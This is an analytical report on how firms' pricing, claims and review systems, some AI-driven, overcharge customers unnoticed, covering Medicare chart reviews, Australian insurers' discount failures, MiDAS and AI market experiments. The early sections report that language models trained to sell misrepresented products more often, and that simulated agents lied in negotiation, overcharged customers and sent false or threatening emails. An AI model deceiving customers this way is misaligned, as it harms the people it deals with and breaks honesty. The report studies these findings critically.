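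Data brokers, which trade in personal information, make similar mistakes. Sapiezynski (2024) summarises five field tests involving 15 brokers. People with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, so a retailer can't expect to solve the problem by changing supplier. A retailer that checks its data against the customers it knows best would also overestimate the data's accuracy, because brokers tend to be right about those people.

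### Training a model to sell

An AI system that writes advertisements or negotiates prices can mislead customers directly. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a language model to sell more makes it less honest. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, each write pairs of sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Another language model played 20 customers, who chose between the two pitches for each product. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

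After training, the models wrote pitches for 1,024 new products under instructions to stay truthful, and another language model compared each pitch with the product's description. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the description didn't mention silicone.

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
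|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

El and Zou's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the honesty check three times, and it flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's pitches and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained one's. Nearly all of the rise depends on the single low reading of 1.76%. Misrepresentation rose more clearly in Qwen, whose sales barely increased.

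A repeat of the experiment provides better evidence. It described the simulated customers by traits such as age and income instead of a life story. Llama, trained on pitches and comments, won 57.1% of contests in this version, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Every check after training found a higher rate than any check before training. Across both experiments, average misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, though several of the increases were smaller than the variation between checks. Training for sales seems to have slightly increased misrepresentation by these models, from a low starting rate.

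Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They judged only the text and had no product to compare it with. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might know enough to punish false claims, which would weaken the effect. They also found that OpenAI's training service rejected an attempt to train a model on election messages, but they know of no comparable block on training for sales.

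A seller that haggles has more room to mislead. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had AI agents bargain over groceries. If a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2, they are haggling over the $1 difference, known as the surplus. The researchers first tested five existing models, including versions of Claude and GPT. When only one side knew the other's price limit, that side tended to mislead, as judged by a language model, but it usually got the worse deal.

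The results were different when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model purely to earn more. As a seller, it raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. Its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, although nothing in the training rewarded lying. With one method, the average price was higher than the buyer's limit, so the buyer, an untrained copy of the model, would have done better to refuse the deal.

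A real customer doesn't know the seller's limit, so they can't tell how much of the surplus they have lost. The wording of the messages may not help them, since in one example agents from before and after training sent almost identical pleasantries and differed only in their offers. The firm might notice that it is closing fewer deals, as agents did after training against each other. These results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a larger model might behave differently.

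### Reputation, warranties and liability

Ratings and warranties can discourage a dishonest seller if buyers discover the truth after the sale. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item advertised honestly and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could leave a rating. On average, 45.8 of 357 sales in a run (about 13%) were deceptive.

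Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a warranty to items they advertised as high-quality. The seller set aside $8, and the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8 if it was false. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, a seller who cheats under warranty earns 6 − 8p dollars per item on average. When p exceeds one quarter, this is less than the $4 an honest seller earns, so buyers don't have to challenge every false claim to deter cheating. With warranties available, deceptive sales fell to 14 of about 462, or 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

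The warranties reduced deceptive sales much less in a simulated price war, where there were 8.0 per run compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. These figures are uncertain because each condition had only five runs. The larger limitation is that the buyers always found out what they had bought.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied services whose buyers don't find out whether they were overcharged, as with some car repairs and medical treatment. GPT-5.1 played both experts and customers. Each customer had a small or a large problem, and only the expert knew which. An expert could fix a small problem cheaply and bill for the expensive treatment. The customer would see the same result and the same price as if the problem had been large.

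Experts with no instruction to care about customers planned to cheat almost every time. Customers looked mainly at prices and kept coming back when they were low. Erlei and Meub also tried a liability rule that forced experts to solve every problem. The rule stopped experts from giving too little treatment, which customers could notice because their problem remained, but the overcharging continued.

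Letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with before had mixed results. When experts had no stated goal, customers' total gains over 16 rounds rose from $103 to $184. When experts were instructed to maximise their own income, customers' gains fell from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they could have had by staying out of the market. People may be harder to fool than these simulated customers, since reputation has had more consistent benefits in experiments with humans. But people who never discover an overcharge can't rate the expert accurately.

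### Falling revenue and false messages

Financial pressure might lead an agent to deceive even if nobody has trained it for sales. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation. Thirteen AI models ran rival businesses and emailed one another over 20 simulated years. The instructions told them to run the business profitably and neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Of the 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained a false claim, a threat, manipulation or a proposal to fix prices. False claims made up about two thirds of these.

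Li and colleagues found no detectable link between such emails and falling revenue. An agent whose revenue had dropped over the previous three days had 0.85 times the usual odds of sending one, but the margin of error ran from 0.28 to 2.45, so falling revenue could have cut the odds by almost three quarters or more than doubled them. The test was weak because only 196 emails came from agents that had enough sales history at the time. It also couldn't show whether a profit goal makes agents deceptive, because every agent had one.

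Two other circumstances had clearer effects. The odds were 1.65 times as high if the other agent had recently sent a misleading or threatening email, and 1.58 times as high if the sender was short of stock. The stock shortage result weakened when different language models classified the emails. All the emails went to business rivals, and an agent might treat customers differently.

Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. A language model read summaries of the agents' reasoning and found no clear intention to mislead behind any of 131 emails containing false claims, though summaries can omit such an intention. The false claims included 137 about payments, all of which the agents could have checked in their own bank records. A firm could run that check automatically, without waiting for revenue to fall or for anyone to complain. It would help catch false statements about payments or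 stock, but it would miss prices that are too high, because they don't contradict any record.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people notice a bad deal. In this experiment, AI agents traded employees' belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 staff in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. An agent then negotiated for each person without consulting them again.

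Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most powerful model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning people handed over the goods, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants didn't know which run was real or how the runs differed until they had finished a survey.

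The weaker agents did worse. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

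The survey showed little sign of this gap. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. They could see the results of all four runs before ranking them, which is more than a customer can usually see.

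These ratings suggest that a firm relying on complaints would have taken a long time to discover the problem. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bike has no obvious reason to object. Complaints exposed more than a quarter of the Australian breaches that cost customers money, but a person has to know or suspect that something went wrong before complaining. Anthropic could measure the gap because it had put the same items through both models. A firm could likewise send a random sample of negotiations to a second model and compare the prices.

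The survey is too small to show that people can't tell the difference. A split of 17 to 11 is consistent with 41% to 78% of people preferring the stronger agent. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.2 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, and the true difference could be as large as 0.7. The fairness averages can also hide unfair deals, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. Some participants may also have noticed the difference but not cared about a few dollars.

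Project Deal also differed from a firm selling to the public. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and the agents on both sides worked for individuals, so no company profited from the bad deals or had to decide whether to report them. Anthropic asked participants for their opinions, whereas a dissatisfied customer has to take the trouble to complain. The real run used only Opus, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

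## What firms' own checks miss: medical coding and insurance discounts

Customers who can't recognise an overcharge depend on the firm to find it. Large firms check their own transactions, but they can design a one-way review, which looks for errors that cost the firm money and not for errors in its favour.

Outsiders rarely see which errors a firm corrected and which it left alone. Two cases offer a partial view. Private health insurers in the United States tell the government when they add or delete a patient's diagnosis, so researchers can count both. In Australia, a regulator made insurers search five years of records for discounts they had promised but not delivered. The Australian failures came from fixed pricing rules, poor records and staff mistakes rather than AI. American insurers use both people and AI to check diagnoses, but the proportions are unknown.

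### How a diagnosis raises a payment

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. Members can choose cover from a private insurer, under an arrangement called Medicare Advantage, and the government then pays the insurer a monthly amount for each of them. It pays more for people it expects to need more care. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), who looks for waste and fraud in its programmes, explains the formula in HHS Office of Inspector General's *Billions in Estimated Medicare Advantage Payments From Chart Reviews Raise Concerns* (2019):

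payment = base rate × risk score

The risk score is the sum of a number for the person's age and similar characteristics, plus a number for each costly condition diagnosed in the previous year. A diagnosis counts only if a medical record from a face-to-face visit that year supports it.

Doctors' offices send diagnoses to the insurer with their bills, and they sometimes leave diagnoses out or submit them in error. In a chart review, the insurer checks the medical records for these mistakes. A reviewer can list every diagnosis the records support and compare that list with what the insurer has already reported, to find diagnoses the insurer may need to add or delete.

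Suppose the base rate is $1,000 a month. A patient's age scores 0.5, diabetes scores 0.1, and heart failure and depression score 0.3 each. The doctor's office reported diabetes and heart failure, but the patient's records support diabetes and depression.

| | Conditions on file | Risk score | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | Diabetes, heart failure | 0.9 | $900 |
| After a two-way review | Diabetes, depression | 0.9 | $900 |
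| After a one-way review | Diabetes, heart failure, depression | 1.2 | $1,200 |

The original payment was correct because the two mistakes cancelled out. The one-way review fixed only one of them, so the government now overpays by $300 a month. Every change the reviewer made was accurate, so an auditor who checked only those changes would find nothing wrong.

### Additions and deletions

The inspector general studied chart reviews from 2016, which affected payments in 2017. Insurers added diagnoses in 99.3% of them and deleted diagnoses in 0.7%. The additions raised payments by an estimated $6.9 billion and the deletions lowered them by $196.5 million, a net gain to insurers of $6.7 billion. That estimate covers only diagnoses that appeared in a chart review but in no treatment record that year.

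The HHS Office of Inspector General counted each Medicare contract separately, so a large company can appear many times. Chart reviews increased payments under 410 of the 426 contracts, decreased them under eight and left them unchanged under eight. Under almost half of the 410, the insurer deleted no diagnoses. Under one contract, added diagnoses increased payments by $507.3 million, while deleted diagnoses reduced them by about $780,000.

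These counts don't prove that insurers ignored false diagnoses, because the inspector general did not compare the additions with patients' medical records. Insurers could argue that doctors' offices leave out far more conditions than they invent. An office that bills for each treatment has less reason than the insurer to record every long-standing illness. If offices do mostly leave conditions out, even a careful review that looked for both missing and false diagnoses would produce mostly additions.

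Deleting a diagnosis also takes more work than adding one. A single record can justify an addition, but before deleting a diagnosis, the insurer must check that no other visit that year supports it. Medicare's rules also allow an insurer to add a diagnosis without saying which visit it came from, but require it to identify the original record to delete one. Diagnoses with no link to a visit accounted for $2.7 billion of the payments.

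These reasons probably don't explain the whole imbalance. Insurers submitted 40.6 million chart reviews that added diagnoses and 273,118 that deleted them. If reviewers were equally good at finding missing and false diagnoses, doctors' offices must have left out roughly 150 diagnoses for every false one they recorded. The ratio is still about 60 to one after excluding the many additions that repeated a diagnosis already on file from treatment.

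Medicare's own estimates suggest that false entries were more common than insurers' deletions imply. The agency that runs the programme put overpayments for unsupported diagnoses at $40 billion between 2013 and 2016, or $10 billion a year. The deletions for 2017 were worth about 2% of that annual figure. The comparison is rough because the years differ and some of the unsupported diagnoses may have come from chart reviews themselves.

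The dollar figures also depend on how insurers reported diagnoses to two data systems. In 2017 Medicare calculated a quarter of each risk score from a newer system and three quarters from an older one that does not show which diagnoses came from chart reviews. The inspector general assumed that insurers had sent the same diagnoses to both, as the rules require. If they had sent the chart-review diagnoses only to the newer system, the net gain would fall from $6.7 billion to $1.7 billion. Insurers may also have made deletions in the older system that the inspector general could not see.

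### An insurer that deleted as often as it added

More recent data show a similar imbalance, with one exception. In *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* (2025), the health policy research organisation KFF analysed a sample of 2022 records. It counted patients instead of reviews, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the inspector general's.

| Insurer | Members with a chart review | Members with a payment-raising diagnosis added | Members with a condition removed |
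|---|---|---|---|
| Centene | 73% | 26% | Under 1% |
| UnitedHealth | 77% | 23% | Under 1% |
| CVS Health | 86% | 19% | Under 1% |
| Elevance Health | 82% | 19% | Under 1% |
| Humana | 34% | 9% | Under 1% |
| Kaiser Permanente | 27% | 4% | Just under 4% |
| All insurers | 62% | 17% | Just over 1% |

Kaiser removed conditions for roughly one in seven of the members whose charts it reviewed. The figure was below 3% at Humana and below 2% at the other four large insurers. The same payment formula applies to all six companies, so the prospect of a higher payment doesn't force an insurer to look only for conditions to add. If the other insurers' records contain errors at a rate close to Kaiser's, those insurers are missing or ignoring many false diagnoses.

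Kaiser's records may be different, however. Reviewers might find fewer omissions if doctors report more diagnoses in the first place, and Kaiser might choose charts to review differently. Insurers also collect diagnoses through health questionnaires and check-ups, among other sources, so the total could be unbalanced even if the chart reviews are balanced. KFF excluded cases in which an insurer replaced a whole treatment record, so it could have missed some deletions.

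### When the insurer has the answer in its files

One-way review, which looks only for diagnoses to add, makes it hard to distinguish failing to detect an error from failing to report it. Once a reviewer has listed the diagnoses that a patient's records support, the insurer can find unsupported ones by comparing that list with the diagnoses it has submitted. Nobody has recognised the errors until someone makes that comparison, and a manager can prevent it by asking only for additions.

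The US government has argued that this is unlawful. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly overcharges the government or knowingly keeps money owed to it, and it allows whistleblowers to sue on the government's behalf. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the United States joined a whistleblower's lawsuit against UnitedHealth in 2017. The government alleged that the company used chart reviews to report diagnoses that doctors had not submitted, but did not delete the diagnoses that the same reviews had shown to be invalid.

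According to KFF, by November 2025 the Department of Justice was pursuing or had recently settled cases of this kind against several insurers. These are allegations, and a company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Still, the lawsuits allege that the insurer had the list and chose not to use half of it, which would be a different problem from a pricing model whose error nobody can see.

The role of AI is harder to establish. The inspector general wrote in 2019 that insurers might hire contractors who review charts with trained staff or with AI software, and KFF wrote in 2025 that insurers sometimes use AI tools. Neither separated the AI reviews from the others, so their figures can't show whether AI makes the imbalance better or worse. Insurers that use AI to find extra diagnoses do so to generate revenue. The government bears the loss, and it can't tell from the diagnosis alone whether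 the diagnosis is true.

AI could reduce the cost of two-way review, since software that has read a whole record can also list unsupported diagnoses. It could also preserve the old habit of looking mainly for diagnoses to add. If a developer trains a model on past reviews in which more than 99% of the changes were additions, the training data will contain many examples of missing diagnoses and very few of false ones. The model may then become good at finding only missing diagnoses, even if nobody intends it to favour the insurer.

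### Discounts that customers never received

Australian home and motor insurers often promise discounts to customers who stay with them, hold several policies or make no claims. *When the price is not right* (2023), a report by the Australian regulator ASIC, covers 11 insurers, with 68% of the market, that checked whether they had kept these promises. They had overcharged more than 5.6 million customers and expected to repay over A$815 million, including interest and taxes. The repayments average about A$125 per policy, and some cover several years of overcharging.

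Insurers had already received several warnings. In 2013 ASIC announced that the insurance group Suncorp was fixing its systems after failing to give some customers advertised discounts. A 2015 report by the regulator found that minimum premiums could reduce no-claims discounts, and its chairman reminded the industry of the problem in 2017. Insurers reported more and more pricing breaches between 2018 and 2021. In October 2021 ASIC sued Insurance Australia Limited (IAL) and told all general insurers to look for discounts they had failed to give.

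The 11 insurers then tested 2,000 promises and examined more than 300,000 documents and 30,000 calls. Price floors accounted for more than A$379 million, nearly half of the money they owed. ASIC gives the example of a $100 premium with a 10% discount and a floor of $95. The customer should pay $90. But if the software applies the discount first, the price falls below the floor and the software raises it to $95.

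That mistake can only favour the insurer, because a floor can raise a price but can't lower it. A doctor's coding mistake, by contrast, can cause either an overcharge or an undercharge. Even an insurer that looked equally hard for both would have found only overcharges here, so the A$379 million is not evidence that staff had been correcting undercharges but not overcharges.

ASIC also told insurers to look for promises they had not fully kept, but not for discounts they had given by mistake. The A$815 million therefore shows how much overcharging had built up, and there is no matching figure for undercharging.

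### An algorithm that adjusted the starting price

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* (2023) describes one failure in more detail. Insurance Australia Limited (IAL), which belongs to Insurance Australia Group (IAG), sells policies under the NRMA brand. Between March 2014 and September 2019, it used a fixed rule, which it called a cupping mechanism, to limit how far a customer's premium could fall from one year to the next.

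Suppose a customer paid $1,000 last year. This year's premium before discounts is also $1,000, and the customer has earned 25% off, so the new price should be $750. If the rule lets the price fall by no more than 10%, the customer has to pay at least $900. The algorithm reached that figure by keeping the 25% discount and raising the premium before discounts to $1,200.

The renewal document then showed a starting price of $1,200, a 25% discount and a total of $900. A customer who checked the arithmetic would find it correct. The inflated starting price could also raise the premium in later years, because the company used it in the next calculation.

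The rule affected 1,785,000 renewals of about 705,000 policies. Customers lost A$60.2 million in discounts before taxes, or roughly A$34 per renewal on an average premium of about A$630. Few customers would investigate a difference that small, even if they could see it.

IAL adopted the rule to avoid losing too much revenue to its new discount scheme. The court accepted that staff knew the rule would reduce discounts, that some realised customers wouldn't be able to tell this was happening, and that some raised concerns. IAL had several opportunities to remove the rule between 2014 and 2016. The issue never reached the board, and none of the committees that first approved the rule directly considered whether customers would know about it.

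The rule worked as its designers intended, but it was a failure because IAL had promised customers the full discount. The court found that the company did not intend to mislead anyone, and ASIC had not argued otherwise. IAL pointed out that a companion rule limited price increases, which helped some customers. ASIC replied that both rules protected revenue, since customers who faced large increases might leave.

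In May 2019 an outside service provider alerted IAL to the problem after coming across the same one at another insurer. IAL investigated, reported the matter to ASIC in September and removed the rule that month. It began telling and repaying customers about a year later. IAG's *ASIC civil penalty Federal Court judgment* calls this a "self-identified failure", but the Federal Court of Australia accepted that someone outside the company had identified it first.

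The court fined IAL A$40 million, the largest penalty against an insurer under Australia's financial consumer protection laws, according to ASIC's *IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023). Later that year, RACQ Insurance admitted to misleading customers about how it would apply discounts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RACQ Insurance Limited* (2023) reports at least five million breaches over about five years.

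### Muddle or neglect

ASIC blamed the undelivered discounts on needless complexity, years of underinvestment in systems and data, and the insurers' failure to act on warnings. There is strong evidence of disorganization. Some insurers had no central list of the promises they had made. Some had policy documents promising discounts they never meant to offer, and missed the mistake through repeated revisions. Eight of the 11 insurers found that their own employees or associates had probably missed out on discounts, which is hard to explain if the insurers were deliberately exploiting uninformed customers.

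Many insurers also couldn't work out what they should have charged. To check an old premium, a firm has to rebuild the calculation from the customer's details and the rules in force at the time. When one insurer tried this on a sample of home policies, it could reproduce the price for only 60% of them. Another had recorded 13.5 million manual changes to premiums, but no reason for about 12.5 million of them. Firms can't rely on average premiums instead, because a discount the customer never received raises the average only slightly.

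The insurers had this trouble with rules people had written. To check a machine-learning model that changes every month, a firm would also have to keep each version of the model and the data it used.

However, muddle explains how the failures began better than why they lasted. The insurers decided how much to spend on checking, and they had known about the risk since at least 2013. Some did not look for the same problem in their own businesses when competitors announced large repayments. ASIC found that, in a small number of cases, insurers had identified likely pricing failures and done little or nothing about them. One company avoided the problem by never offering a combined home and motor discount, because it knew its systems couldn't deliver one reliably.

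Expected repayments also varied between insurers, with IAG and RACQ accounting for 82% of the total. The Suncorp company, whose group had overhauled its compliance systems after its 2013 failure, expected to repay A$19.6 million, compared with A$447.2 million at IAG. These totals aren't adjusted for the insurers' size and cover only failures that insurers reported from 2018 onwards, but they are consistent with the idea that insurers watch for this problem after having to fix it once.

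Neglect therefore seems a better description than deceit for most of these companies. A stronger test would be to compare how quickly they noticed overcharges with how quickly they noticed discounts that were too generous. If they found the excessive discounts within weeks, using the same old systems, complexity could not be the main reason the overcharges lasted for years. ASIC did not publish that comparison.

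Some internal checks worked. The review of sales calls was generally positive about insurers' ability to catch staff who departed from approved scripts. At one insurer, one call revealed that staff had not applied some discount codes, and further investigation uncovered an A$3.4 million problem. Checking a few cases in full can expose errors that don't show up in company-wide averages.

### How long Australian firms take to find breaches

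Insurers had found many of the pricing failures they reported after ASIC's order soon after the failures began. Among the 423 reports with usable dates, insurers had identified two thirds of the breaches within 90 days of their start, and the median was 52 days. But 15% had lasted at least a year, including 35 that had lasted more than five years. Another 181 reports lacked a start or discovery date, so the share of breaches across all reports that lasted at least a year could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

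Counting reports also gives a small mistake the same weight as a large one. The IAL rule ran for more than five years and affected 611,000 customers or groups of customers, while another report might concern one person.

Delays in handling breaches are common across Australian finance. Firms took an average of 415 days to identify the breaches they reported in 2023–24 and 59 days to investigate them, according to Mondaq. A minority of very old breaches raise the 415-day average, since most investigations began within a year. Money Management reported that at 14 low-reporting firms ASIC reviewed separately, the average breach took 534 days to reach the regulator and 632 days to end in compensation. Investigations at these firms took only 39 days on average, and ifa, a publication for financial advisers, reported that ASIC attributed the delays mainly to slow identification.

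Complaints reveal more than a quarter of the breaches that cost customers money, but they are probably less useful for finding overcharges. ASIC warned insurers not to rely on them, because customers can't see which discounts a firm has applied. Staff find more breaches than customers do. Money Management's *Small AFSLs on the rise but breach reporting low* says that staff or business units identified 48% of the breaches in one of ASIC's annual reports, but that figure covers breaches of every kind, including many that cost customers nothing.

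The latest data in ASIC's *Reportable situations data dashboard* (2026) cover only the breaches that firms report, so they don't show how many occur. Firms made 11,838 reports in 2025–26, slightly fewer than the 12,001 of the previous year. About 18% of licensed financial services firms reported at least one breach, up from 14%. Among firms with revenue of A$1 billion or more, 76% did, so about a quarter of these largest firms reported none.

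A firm that reports nothing may have had no serious breaches, may not have looked, or may have kept quiet. ASIC publishes what firms submit without verifying it. Professional Planner's *Breach reporting dashboard leaves misconduct shrouded in mystery* (2025) describes heads of financial advice firms discussing how to report enough breaches to look diligent but too few to attract attention. This is an anecdote from one part of the industry, but it suggests that firms are hard to compare by their number of reports, because the firm with the most may have the best checks.

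Rule changes also complicate comparisons over time. Since June 2025, firms have not had to report certain breaches that affect no more than ten customers, cost those customers A$1,000 or less in total and take no more than 60 days to fix. Firms usually discover breaches that affect a single customer sooner than larger ones, so dropping small breaches from the data could make detection look slower even if it had not slowed.

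## Cost-cutting uses compared: does the purpose matter, or who bears the loss?

Australian insurers failed for years to give customers promised discounts. Mistakes in a cost-cutting system might go unnoticed just as long if customers bear the loss, so the insurers' case doesn't show that mistakes are harder to detect in pricing systems. Six well-known cases allow a rough comparison. At Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and Zillow, the company itself soon bore much of the loss. In the other three, the losses fell first on benefit claimants in Michigan, an Air Canada passenger and, allegedly, patients insured by UnitedHealth. Only Zillow was using its system to generate revenue.

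### Savings that fell short

Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot works out what callers want and passes them to the right specialist. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised.

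Bank staff had told their union, the Finance Sector Union, that calls were going up. *WIN*, a union post for members, says the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank refused to be open about call volumes. By the union's account, managers then admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months. The bank told the magazine Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

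The mistake was a staffing decision by managers, not a wrong output from the bot, and it is unclear whether the bot caused any of the extra calls. The bank was paying overtime because of the mistake when it announced the cuts or soon afterwards, but it changed its mind only after call staff had objected and their union had started a legal dispute. At the bank's annual meeting, the chairman also said "We made a mistake" about Kathryn Sullivan, according to the news agency AAP. She had lost her job after 25 years at the bank, and had spent the last few teaching a chatbot how to respond to customers.

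Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to change course. It froze hiring in customer service in 2023 and by 2024 had effectively replaced 700 people with a chatbot, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*. Service got worse, customers were dissatisfied, and in May 2025 the company said it was hiring people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025). An outside commentator quoted by the trade publication CX Dive said customers had increasingly complained about impersonal service and difficulty reaching a person.

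By Siemiatkowski's account, Klarna's managers paid most attention to cost, and quality suffered in ways the cost figures didn't show. This is the same kind of mistake that the original claim attributes to revenue systems, so a narrow measure can hide errors in either kind of use.

Klarna reversed only part of its plan. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was still "very much" AI-first and was hiring freelance agents for its outsourcing division. CX Dive reported Siemiatkowski as saying that by the third quarter of 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

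A company might keep a chatbot that gives bad answers because it can still cost less than staff. Suppose a call costs $6 if a person answers it and $1 if a bot does. A customer who gets a bad answer from the bot rings again and reaches a person, so the company spends $7 on a problem that staff would have solved for $6. If the bot gets 200 out of 1,000 calls wrong, the total cost is $2,200. The company has a reason to investigate because it expected to spend $1,000, but it also has a reason to keep the bot because staff would have cost $6,000. These figures don't include any loss from customers who give up instead of ringing back, some of whom may leave later.

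### Refusals that look like savings

Wrongly refusing claims can save an insurer money even after successful appeals. Suppose its model refuses 1,000 claims of $1,000 each, and the insurer should have paid 100 of them. Those 100 mistakes save it $100,000. If ten of the claimants appeal and win, and each appeal costs $200 to handle, the insurer pays $12,000 in claims and handling costs and is still $88,000 better off. A manager reviewing the results will see lower spending on claims and hardly any appeals.

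Appeals also give a poor estimate of how often the model is wrong. In this example, 10% of refusals were wrong, but only 1% led to an appeal, and every appeal succeeded. The success rate of appeals would put the model's error rate at 100%, while the share of refusals overturned would put it at 1%. To measure the error rate, the insurer would have to check a random sample of refusals, just as a sales team would have to call a random sample of rejected leads.

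Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made mistakes of this sort on a large scale, even though it is a public body with no shareholders. It was short of money. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The agency later introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting benefit fraud that seems to have been simpler automation rather than AI.

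Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that an initial state review found 93% were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) describes the 93% more narrowly, as the error rate in cases the computer system decided, so multiplying 50,000 by 93% could overstate the number of false accusations. The figure is still better evidence than a success rate on appeal, because it comes from a review of the cases themselves.

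Someone the state accuses of fraud finds out when the letter or the deduction arrives, whereas an overcharged hotel guest may never suspect anything. The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged, when it settled a class action, that the agency had seized wages and tax refunds. The news site Bridge Michigan followed Jason Doss, a Ford worker accused of fraud, who had lost more than $14,000 as the agency took a quarter of each pay cheque. The agency continued after a federal judge ordered a halt to collections in January 2017, and took another $196.36 the day after the state settled the federal lawsuit.

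People outside the agency therefore had plenty of evidence of a problem early on. But the agency treated each accusation as fraud it had caught, so more false accusations would have looked like better enforcement. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state's review became public in December 2016, more than three years after the faulty decisions began. The state resisted paying damages until its Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, though not everyone it had wrongly accused was eligible (Michigan Public, 2022).

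MiDAS is also much harder to classify by purpose than by who lost the money. It counts as a cost-cutting use because it was meant to reduce what the agency paid out in benefits, but the agency also collected money from people's wages, which is closer to raising income.

### The dispute over nH Predict

The lawsuit over nH Predict concerns care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool, which the patients suing UnitedHealth describe as AI. A Medicare Advantage insurer keeps whatever it doesn't spend on care from the monthly payments it receives. The patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse care their policies covered, although it had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

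In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate investigation, which found that the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because the company might previously have paid for care that patients didn't need. The company also started using naviHealth and the tool at about the same time, so the increase could have come from new managers or new targets rather than the tool.

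In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, how much money the company expected to save, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. The company must also produce records of how it evaluates and pays staff who recommend care. But it may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines the tool is based on. The patients' lawyers therefore can't use this order to run old cases through the tool and count its mistakes.

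In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Seven years after the tool came into use, nobody has established in court whether there was a failure. Patients know that the insurer refused their care, but they can't easily tell whether software influenced the decision or whether a careful doctor would have decided differently.

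### A chatbot's promise to a passenger

Air Canada's mistake was much smaller and easier to prove. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. According to its decision, Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot gave wrong advice about bereavement fares and linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted that advice. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the discount within a week.

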